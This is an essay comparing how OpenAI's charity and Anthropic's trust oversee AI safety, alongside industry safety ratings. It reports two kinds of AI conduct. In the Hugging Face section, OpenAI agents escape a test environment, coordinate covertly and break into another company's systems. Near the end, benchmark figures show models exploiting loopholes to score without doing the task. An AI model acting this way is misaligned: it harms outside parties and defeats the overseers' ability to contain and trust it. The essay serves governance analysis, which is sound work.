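In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation in which the charity would own shares but no longer have control. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that the Japanese company SoftBank had invested $30 billion with the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring did not go ahead.

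More than 50 Californian non-profits, foundations and labour groups asked the state's attorney general to stop the plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). Leading AI researchers and legal experts, including three Nobel laureates, signed a separate open letter, "Not for Private Gain". Musk was also suing to block the plan. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all.

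Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) said in a letter to the attorney general that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. Its lawyers also wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its unusual governance. Obsolete points out that this is hard to reconcile with a news report that one funding round had attracted more money than OpenAI wanted. If the lawyers were right, some investors expected the charity's control to cost them money, which is evidence that they took it seriously. But SoftBank's finance chief said of the revised plan that "nothing has really changed", so SoftBank apparently did not expect the remaining control to cost it much.

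The charity's board controlled OpenAI when the company proposed to end that control, so it was evidently willing to consider giving it up. The board changed course only after months of public criticism, while two attorneys general, who supervise charities on the public's behalf, were deciding whether to object to the plan.

OpenAI completed a revised restructuring, which it called a recapitalisation, in October 2025. The table compares it with what came before.

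| | Capped-profit company | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business? | The charity | No longer the charity | The charity |
| Do investors' returns have a cap? | Yes | Reportedly not for all investors | Apparently not |
| What must directors put first? | The mission | Nothing; they balance several interests | The mission on safety and security; a balance on everything else |

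In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he had secured concessions that would ensure OpenAI prioritised safety. In *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, the critics behind the open letter, called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan but still "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission".

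### Who can stop a release now?

The OpenAI Foundation, as the charity is now called, owns about 26% of OpenAI Group, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. Its control comes from separate Class N shares, which let it appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its entire stake and keep control. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company, or create most kinds of new shares that could vote for directors.

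These powers appear in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). It gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but does not describe the power to remove them as "sole", so other shareholders may also be able to remove directors.

The memorandum also requires OpenAI Group's charter to say that, on safety and security issues, directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example of a six-month delay, OpenAI Group's board would have to disregard the $6 billion that shareholders stood to lose.

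A new model should pass through three stages before its release:

1. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards.
2. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough.
3. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require further safeguards or halt the release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

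If the committee examines every model, this works like Sah and Stiglitz's chain of two reviewers. It works less well if the committee instead has to notice a problem and object. Under the memorandum, the committee is to have "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, but OpenAI has published neither the contract that grants this right nor its definition of safety and security. The committee also depends on the company's staff for its test results, so it may well repeat their mistakes.

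The law professor Robert Bartlett expects the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). However, an active role is harder because nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they supervise themselves. Ellen Aprill, an expert on charity law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

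The other is that the Foundation has a lot of money at stake. Its shares are worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 5% would cost it about $10 billion. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and that minimum is about a tenth of the loss. Directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests in a safety decision, but a director could argue that money for the Foundation's grants serves the mission.

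Until September 2026, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only Foundation director who did not sit on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation then appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. He can observe OpenAI Group's board meetings but not vote. His appointment seems to satisfy the condition in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors must not sit on OpenAI Group's board. California's version of the condition refers to "at least one current" director besides Kolter, which could mean someone who was already on the Foundation's board in 2025.

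Weiss worries that outside directors who care about the mission may understand the technology less well than the founders, which matters most when a danger is highly technical. Kolter and Christiano are AI researchers, so this objection applies less to them. A lack of time and staff may be a bigger problem. The committee's members are part-time, and the critics' later report, by Not For Private Gain (2026), found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

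### Two delays

Most of what the public knows about the committee's work comes from Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman of betraying OpenAI's founding principles. By then Musk owned a competing AI developer, and Altman called the suit an attempt to slow down a rival (Herszenhorn and Ghaffary, 2025, *Musk's lawyer vows continued legal battle to unwind OpenAI restructuring*). Musk lost in May 2026. The trial evidence helps show whether the charity restrains the company, although Musk's defeat does not settle that question.

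Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that the charity's control has an effect, because a delay costs money and a committee that existed only for show would be unlikely to ask for one. How strong this evidence is depends on facts that remain private. A week's delay to finish paperwork would be much weaker evidence than three months spent fixing a dangerous ability while a rival took customers. We also don't know whether the delays came before or after the recapitalisation. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they strongly opposed.

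At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that OpenAI Group "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked whether the Foundation had staff for safety research, so he may not have meant to describe its legal powers. But Not For Private Gain raises the concern that OpenAI's leaders see the Foundation mainly as a way to give money away.

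OpenAI's own rules are also less settled than the memorandum suggests. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its safety framework, and therefore California law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this and says the framework's wording was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026). In May, OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Unlike the older framework, it mostly excludes models that OpenAI uses only internally. Breaking the new framework can lead to penalties under SB 53, so OpenAI now has a stronger legal reason to follow it than to follow the older, stricter one.

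### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in what it thought was an isolated environment. Not For Private Gain describes how the attack developed, relying largely on OpenAI's disclosures, an outside investigation and news reports:

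- On 12 May, agents that should have been working separately began to exchange messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team noticed this that month but did not realise its significance.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.
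- The following weekend, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code.
- Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

A power to halt releases cannot prevent damage that a model does before anyone proposes to release it. But the committee also oversees safety practices while models are being developed. OpenAI admits that no monitoring software watched the agents during these evaluations. The committee could probably have insisted on such monitoring, or on keeping the tests suspended after 4 July. Not For Private Gain found no public information about whether anyone told the committee of the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

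The critics argue that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. That seems right, at least after the June warnings, but it does not prove that anyone put profit first. The staff who let the evaluation continue may have misunderstood what they saw. If so, the failure was that a warning stopped well below the directors, and the charity could have prevented it only by making sure such warnings reached its committee.

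OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and a sign that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered. It promised more isolated test environments and more spending on intervening when agents misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that in September the company published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". OpenAI has since paused some training and shelved a model, but a pause that managers choose themselves does not show that the charity restrained them.

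Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so the problem is not limited to companies controlled by a charity. But the critics consider OpenAI's case the most serious, and the charity's control did not prevent it.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court, alleging that it tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he sees the Hugging Face attack as the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and not all of them were cyberattacks on outsiders. No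 court has yet ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint about being singled out is fair, but it is not a defence if OpenAI's own safeguards were inadequate.

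The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000. But the court could count violations differently, and Bonta also wants it to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, which could cost far more.

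In 2025, Bonta accepted the restructuring partly because the charity, the Foundation, would oversee safety. He is now suing the Foundation as well as the business, OpenAI Group. Neither of his two claims depends on OpenAI's structure, and he could bring similar ones against an ordinary corporation.

The memorandum entitles Bonta's office to quarterly meetings with senior staff from OpenAI Group. But his complaint accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the complaint is right, Bonta can't easily find out how the charity uses its powers, even though he negotiated them.

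### Does the legal form work backwards?

Delaware created the public benefit corporation to give profit-seeking businesses more freedom to serve the public, but OpenAI started with a public mission and adopted the form to make more room for profit. Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that the duty to balance interests, which in a normal start-up protects directors who give up profit for the mission, therefore protects OpenAI's directors when they give up some of the mission for profit. The rule that excuses directors from paying damages for many bad decisions then covers the decisions that a charity would most want to challenge. Because benefiting humanity is a broad aim, a court would have no clear standard for judging whether directors struck the right balance.

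The memorandum partly answers this argument, since it removes the balancing for safety and security. However, many decisions that affect safety don't look like safety decisions. If the board promises investors that revenue will double next year, testers may have too little time to examine each model, even though nobody has asked the committee to approve anything. Goldblatt has this kind of pressure in mind when he says the structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers".

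Goldblatt also compares how OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with the US Department of Defense in February 2026. OpenAI had the more elaborate structure but did not visibly resist the department's demands, while Anthropic resisted at great commercial risk. He concludes that the leaders' convictions, rather than corporate form, explain the difference. That is plausible, but one dispute involving two companies can't show that structure doesn't matter, especially as a company's structure helps to determine who leads it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether its safety committee reviewed the contract with the department.

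Goldblatt still sees some value in OpenAI's structure, because it can make failures more visible and more consequential, and help outsiders respond to them. So far it has not made them very visible. The public learned about the committee's two delays because a competitor sued, and about the attack on Hugging Face because the victim reported it. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, but had not published its first when Not For Private Gain reviewed its record in September 2026.

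### What a listing would change

OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, but according to Bracy it had filed its initial paperwork by July 2026. Bracy wants the US Securities and Exchange Commission to require OpenAI to tell investors how the charity's control could affect them.

If OpenAI sold shares to the public, the Foundation could stay in control by keeping its Class N shares and refusing to let new investors vote for directors. But under the memorandum, the Foundation's own board decides whether to give up those shares, and it must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

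A listing could even strengthen the Foundation's position against investors. They have most power over a company that is about to run out of money, so OpenAI could more easily ignore their threats if the listing raised enough to fund it for several years. But the staff could still threaten to leave together if the board dismissed a chief executive they wanted to keep.

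## Can Anthropic's independent trust restrain the company?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, has no financial stake in the company it oversees. Its trustees can replace a majority of Anthropic's directors, but they can't stop a release themselves, and the founders and employees can reportedly overrule them.

### Why Anthropic set up a trust

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. The company was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors were free to weigh the public's interests against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic argued that this freedom did not make directors answerable to the public or give them a reason to consider its interests. It decided to let trustees with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors. Anthropic expected profit and the public good to be compatible in most decisions, and wanted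 the trust to matter in the few where they conflicted and the effects reached far beyond the company.

The Yale law professor John Morley, who helped design the trust, wrote that the trustees must make sure the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. A trustee who wanted Anthropic to stop selling AI would probably be exceeding her role. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and included a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent.

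### Who votes on what

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of shares. The trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but gives it no claim on profits and no vote on general matters. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds the only Class F share. That share also has no claim on profits, but it carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters. Business partners hold most of the Class N shares, which normally have no votes. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each.

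| | Whom can they appoint and remove? | What can they block or change? |
|---|---|---|
| The trust (Class T) | A majority of the directors | Nothing directly, but its directors can outvote the others |
| The founders (Class F) | The other directors | Anything that goes to a general shareholder vote |
| Employees (Class E) | No directors | Certain limited matters |
| Business partners (Class N) | No directors | Nothing, unless the law gives them a vote |
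| The public (Class A) | No directors while most founders agree | Nothing while most founders agree |
| The board | The chief executive | Releases, budgets and strategy |

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, reports that some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders, and that if they reach no majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders.

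Each founder also owns between 241 million and 245 million ordinary (Class A) shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. Together, the founders' Class A shares make up about a tenth of the company. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Selling or giving away Class A shares would not reduce the votes of the Class F share.

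This arrangement makes Anthropic's public mission harder to abandon than that of most public benefit corporations. A company can give up public benefit status only if its board proposes the change and its shareholders approve it. At Anthropic, the trust's directors could refuse to propose the change and the founders could vote against it, so investors could not force it through even if they bought every Class A share.

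### From a warning to a delay

Suppose Anthropic's testers find that a new model helps criminals break into hospital networks, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to release it anyway. The trustees can't order a delay. As Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out, the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. They can't dismiss Amodei either, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They would have to act through the board:

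1. They learn about the test results from the company or its staff.
2. They advise the directors to delay the release.
3. If the directors refuse, the trustees remove those they elected and choose others.
4. The new directors outvote the rest of the board, and either delay the model or replace Amodei.

Acting through Anthropic's board is slower than OpenAI's arrangement, in which the charity's safety committee can halt a release directly, and criminals might be using the model before the board acted. But a board majority has wider powers than a safety committee, because it also controls budgets, targets and the chief executive's job. The trust is therefore better suited to correcting a company that keeps taking risks than to stopping one bad release. The trustees may not need to remove anyone if the directors believe they would.

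The first step, learning of a problem, may be the hardest. Before the offering, Anthropic's charter required the company to notify the trust ahead of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger loops. An earlier version gave the trust five days' notice before a sale or transfer of shares with at least half the votes, according to another blog post, *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*. Neither notice would alert the trustees to a bad test result. The board's safety and risk committee, which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) covers, is better placed to see such results. But the committee depends on the full board for its authority, so the trust's influence over it depends on the directors the trust has chosen.

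The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. According to loops, the board had seven seats before the offering, and the trust was entitled to fill four. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. For about five months, that left three directors from the trust and three others, including Amodei, the chief executive. The charter then in force let him break a tie, so those three could have outvoted the trust's directors.

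The trust seems to have filled its fourth board seat only in April, when Vas Narasimhan joined. If so, its directors were a majority for only a few weeks before Kreps left. Nothing suggests that the company stopped the trustees from replacing him. But they may need a majority at short notice, and finding a suitable director can take months.

### Who can overrule the trust?

The prospectus's cover states that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions. The charter that loops examined allowed the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. He inferred that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

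The offering changed who could assemble such a majority. Outside investors now have at most 49.9% of the general votes, so they can't win even a simple majority of them without founders' support. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new rules as letting the founders overrule the trust with the employees' support. Libnanews adds that the trust's share can be amended only under its own conditions, separate from the ordinary 50.1% vote.

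If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is better protected from Wall Street than from Anthropic's management. Its protection from management depends on how large a majority of employees must agree and whether they would side with the founders.

Most of OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman against the board in 2023, which is a reason to think Anthropic's employees would side with management against the trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, described employees whose pay includes shares as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about the social mission. However, many of Anthropic's staff reportedly fear that its strongest models are unsafe.

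Their choice would probably depend on what the trust had done. Employees who shared the testers' worries might support delaying the hospital-hacking model, but they would be less likely to support dismissing a chief executive they admired. The trust may therefore be weakest when it tries to use its greatest power, as OpenAI's charity found in 2023.

### Ben & Jerry's risk

Critics of arrangements like Anthropic's usually expect the people protecting the mission to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff want their shares to rise. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that they may also do too much. They call people like the trustees "self-appointed mission guardians". Guardians can override investors, who can't replace them in the ordinary way. It is also hard to reward guardians for doing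 the job well, because benefit to humanity is harder to measure than profit. Guardians might harm both investors and the mission as the guardians themselves understand it. Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company where they think it first came true.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for its progressive politics. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to give it a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

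In July 2021, the Ben & Jerry's board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided to announce, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors considered those sales inconsistent with the social mission. Opponents of the decision boycotted Ben & Jerry's and Unilever, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor intervened. The directors and Unilever fought three legal proceedings, one of which was still ongoing in May 2026. During the dispute, Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company's market value fell by billions of dollars, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

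The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022, before the licence expired, Unilever let the Israeli company keep selling the ice cream there permanently. In 2025, Unilever moved its ice cream businesses into a separate company, so the directors could no longer cause it this kind of trouble.

Fried and Reiter see a similar pattern at OpenAI, where the failed attempt to dismiss Altman put investors at risk, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors. Something equivalent might happen at Anthropic if new directors appointed by the trust dismissed Amodei for taking too many risks, and the best researchers then moved to a less careful developer to continue the same work.

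The Ben & Jerry's case is good evidence that guardians can undermine their own aims, but weaker evidence about the cost to investors. During the dispute, Unilever made an unpopular and unsuccessful £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, so the boycott was probably not the only reason its value fell. OpenAI is a doubtful second case, since Altman's dismissal was reportedly not about safety. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

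Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a policy, but Unilever controlled the operations needed to carry it out. Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the board that runs the whole company, so those directors could enforce a delay, at least until someone overruled the trust.

Writing before the offering, Fried and Reiter understood that a large majority of investors could dismiss Anthropic's trustees. They called this power a "kill switch" and thought it might explain why Anthropic had avoided a crisis like OpenAI's. But they accepted that it also makes the trust less able to protect the public. An override held by founders and employees involves the same trade-off, because it could protect the company from a reckless trust but could also stop the trust from restraining reckless managers.

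They also argue that if only one or two developers have guardians, even wise and secure ones, competitors will take whatever profitable opportunities the guardians turn down. In the hospital example, a six-month delay at Anthropic protects patients only if no rival releases a model with the same ability in the meantime. The delay could still help if the dangerous ability is unusual, or if Anthropic finds a fix that others can copy.

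### What the trustees have done so far

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October 2026, they filled four of the trust's five seats, according to Lichtenberg. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

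Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left the trust in April 2024 for a government job. Jason Matheny had left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with the policy work of RAND, a research organisation, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

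The directors the trust has chosen have similar backgrounds. They include Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Loops infers that the trust also appointed Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. An earlier critic complained in the online essay *What could be more topical on the EAF* that at least one of the trust's directors had no visible focus on the risk of human extinction. People who have run large organisations may be good at questioning a chief executive, but they will need others to tell them when a technical explanation is wrong.

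The public knows little about the trust's work beyond these appointments, which don't show whether it has changed any decision about a model. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The trust's appointees apparently weren't yet a majority of the board, so we can't attribute that decision to the trust. We can't infer much from the absence of a public dispute either, because the trustees may have privately persuaded Anthropic to be more careful, agreed with everything it did, or failed to notice a problem. Ben & Jerry's directors disagreed with Unilever for two decades before outsiders could see how their arrangement would work under strain.

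The best evidence that the trust can restrain Anthropic would be a case in which the founders wanted to release a profitable model, the trustees objected, and the company held it back. Anthropic's public shares began trading only on 19 November 2026, so there has been little time to see how the trust responds to stock market pressure.

### What investors were told about giving up profit

In a September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic told prospective investors that its structure could lead to decisions that "negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock", The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. NDTV Profit reports that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. Anthropic also warned buyers of Class A shares that they would generally be unable to affect a vote "regardless of how they vote". These shareholders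 knew the terms when they bought, so Milton Friedman's objection to executives who spend shareholders' money without their agreement applies less to them.

A warning in a prospectus is still weak evidence that Anthropic will give up much profit. Companies have a legal reason to disclose anything that might lower the share price, and they lose little by doing so. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay for safety in the prospectus because it wants to sound as normal as possible. He also reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

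Anthropic's finances give the trust some room to insist on a delay. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had about $131 billion on hand even before the offering, so investors can't easily threaten to let it close, as they can with Weiss's start-up. But he also puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Amazon and Google supply much of that computing power. They hold Class N shares and have almost no votes, but they do have informal control of the kind Weiss described.

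The founders have their own money at stake. If a delay lowered the share price by 5%, each founder's holding would lose about $1 billion in value. A founder who had already given away 80% of that holding would lose about $200 million. The founders' pledge to give away 80% therefore reduces the personal cost of a delay, though a founder who cares about the charities that will receive the money may still count the full $1 billion as a loss.

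### After the founders leave

The founders' control ends if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days and a further 450-day period then passes. Anthropic would then take back the Class F share without paying for it. The public, through its Class A shares, would decide general votes and elect some of the directors, while the trust would keep its right to elect the majority. KSL reports that the board would also become staggered, which normally means that only some directors face election each year.

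The trust could then protect the mission from the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales blamed for "amoral drift". A bidder who bought all of Anthropic's Class A shares would still control only a minority of the board. To control the rest, he would have to persuade the trustees or change the trust. If the founders' role in overruling the trust passed to Class A holders, he might need only the employees' support, and he could offer to buy their shares at a high price.

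Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The danger Fried and Reiter describe would be greatest then, because trustees who choose their own successors would no longer face founders with the votes and standing to oppose them.

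## Do AI developers with different legal forms treat safety differently?

OpenAI's charity and Anthropic's trust have faced few public tests, so it helps to compare these companies with developers that have nothing similar. Outside reviewers rate OpenAI and Anthropic somewhat higher on safety than Alphabet, Meta and xAI. But four of the five companies have weakened their promise to stop if their models became too dangerous. Differences in leaders, products and money could also explain the ratings just as well as legal form.

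The legal forms are also less distinct than their names suggest. Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* says Alphabet and Meta pioneered share structures that let founders keep control while owning a minority of the company. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has a similar structure, and Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general votes. Only OpenAI has no founders with such voting power.

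### Three companies and their missions

In her November 2026 study for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, Lévesque describes the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and compares them with what the companies have done.

Lévesque concludes that structure alone does not make a company keep to its mission, and that arrangements for balancing profit against wider responsibilities give way under financial pressure. In *Coming Soon* (2026), an announcement of the study, she predicts that stock market listings will make this worse. But she also thinks listings will help outsiders hold developers to their commitments through shareholder campaigns and the disclosure rules for public companies.

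Lévesque's stronger claim, that the companies always choose money over their mission when the two conflict, is harder to defend, because Anthropic seems to have put its mission first at least once, at a financial cost. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and the company gave up the contract because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Lévesque could reply that the refusal may prove profitable later by attracting researchers and customers. But the same could be said of almost any sacrifice, so if we accept that reply, almost no decision could count against her claim.

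Anthropic's refusal also had limits. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed their bans on military use. When asked about Anthropic's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system. He added that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

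### What the safety ratings measure

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the companies. Each area's score is the average of its reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six area scores. The highest possible score is 4.3.

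| | Legal form | Overall score | Governance grade | Rank since winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.66 (C+) | B | Still first |
| OpenAI | PBC under a charity | 2.28 (C) | C | Still in the top three |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | 2.01 (C) | C− | Still in the top three |
| Meta | Founder-controlled corporation | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | Up from sixth to fourth |
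| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which Musk controls | 0.65 (F) | F | Down from fourth to seventh |

The overall scores partly measure legal form, so they are not a clean test of it. One of the four governance indicators is whether a company's structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. But if we leave out the governance area and count each remaining letter grade at its lowest value, the five companies stay in the same order, with scores of about 2.5, 2.1, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is then too small to mean much.

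Companies have also moved up or down the ranking without changing their legal form. Meta rose two places while remaining a founder-controlled corporation. xAI fell three places after winter 2025, but it had already given up its benefit corporation status in May 2024, so that change can't explain the fall. SpaceX's takeover of xAI in February 2026 might explain it, but this was also the first time xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, and answering counts towards the score.

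The reviewers found weak controls under every legal form. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, although the Foundation's committee can overrule those leaders. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could halt a release against the executives' wishes. Meta's safety policy gives the board no power over releases, and xAI's does not specify who decides on them. Anthropic has an executive responsible for its safety policy, but one reviewer noted that no independent party audits its safety evaluations.

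In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored only the policies in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores don't only reflect criteria that are impossible to meet.

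These scores measure companies' promises rather than their conduct. They also don't independently confirm the institute's ranking, because the institute took its indicators for safety policies, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and her colleagues did their work. In an earlier SaferAI rating, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The institute's index places Google DeepMind above Meta.

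Tests of the models themselves produce yet another ranking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. One test measured how often a model exploited a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, two Anthropic models 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. But two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they were reading.

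Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter also chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, so he has an interest in how OpenAI's models score. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, it replaced this with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors were doing. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

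A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped alone, a less careful developer might overtake it, leaving the world no safer. Similarly, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of the AI race, a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. But if every developer adopts the same condition, it could fail just when a pause is most needed, because at most one company can be well ahead at any time, and none is when several are level.

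The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their commitments. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". xAI may have had no such commitment to weaken. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight companies whose policies set conditions for halting development, but not xAI, which did set conditions for halting a model's deployment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

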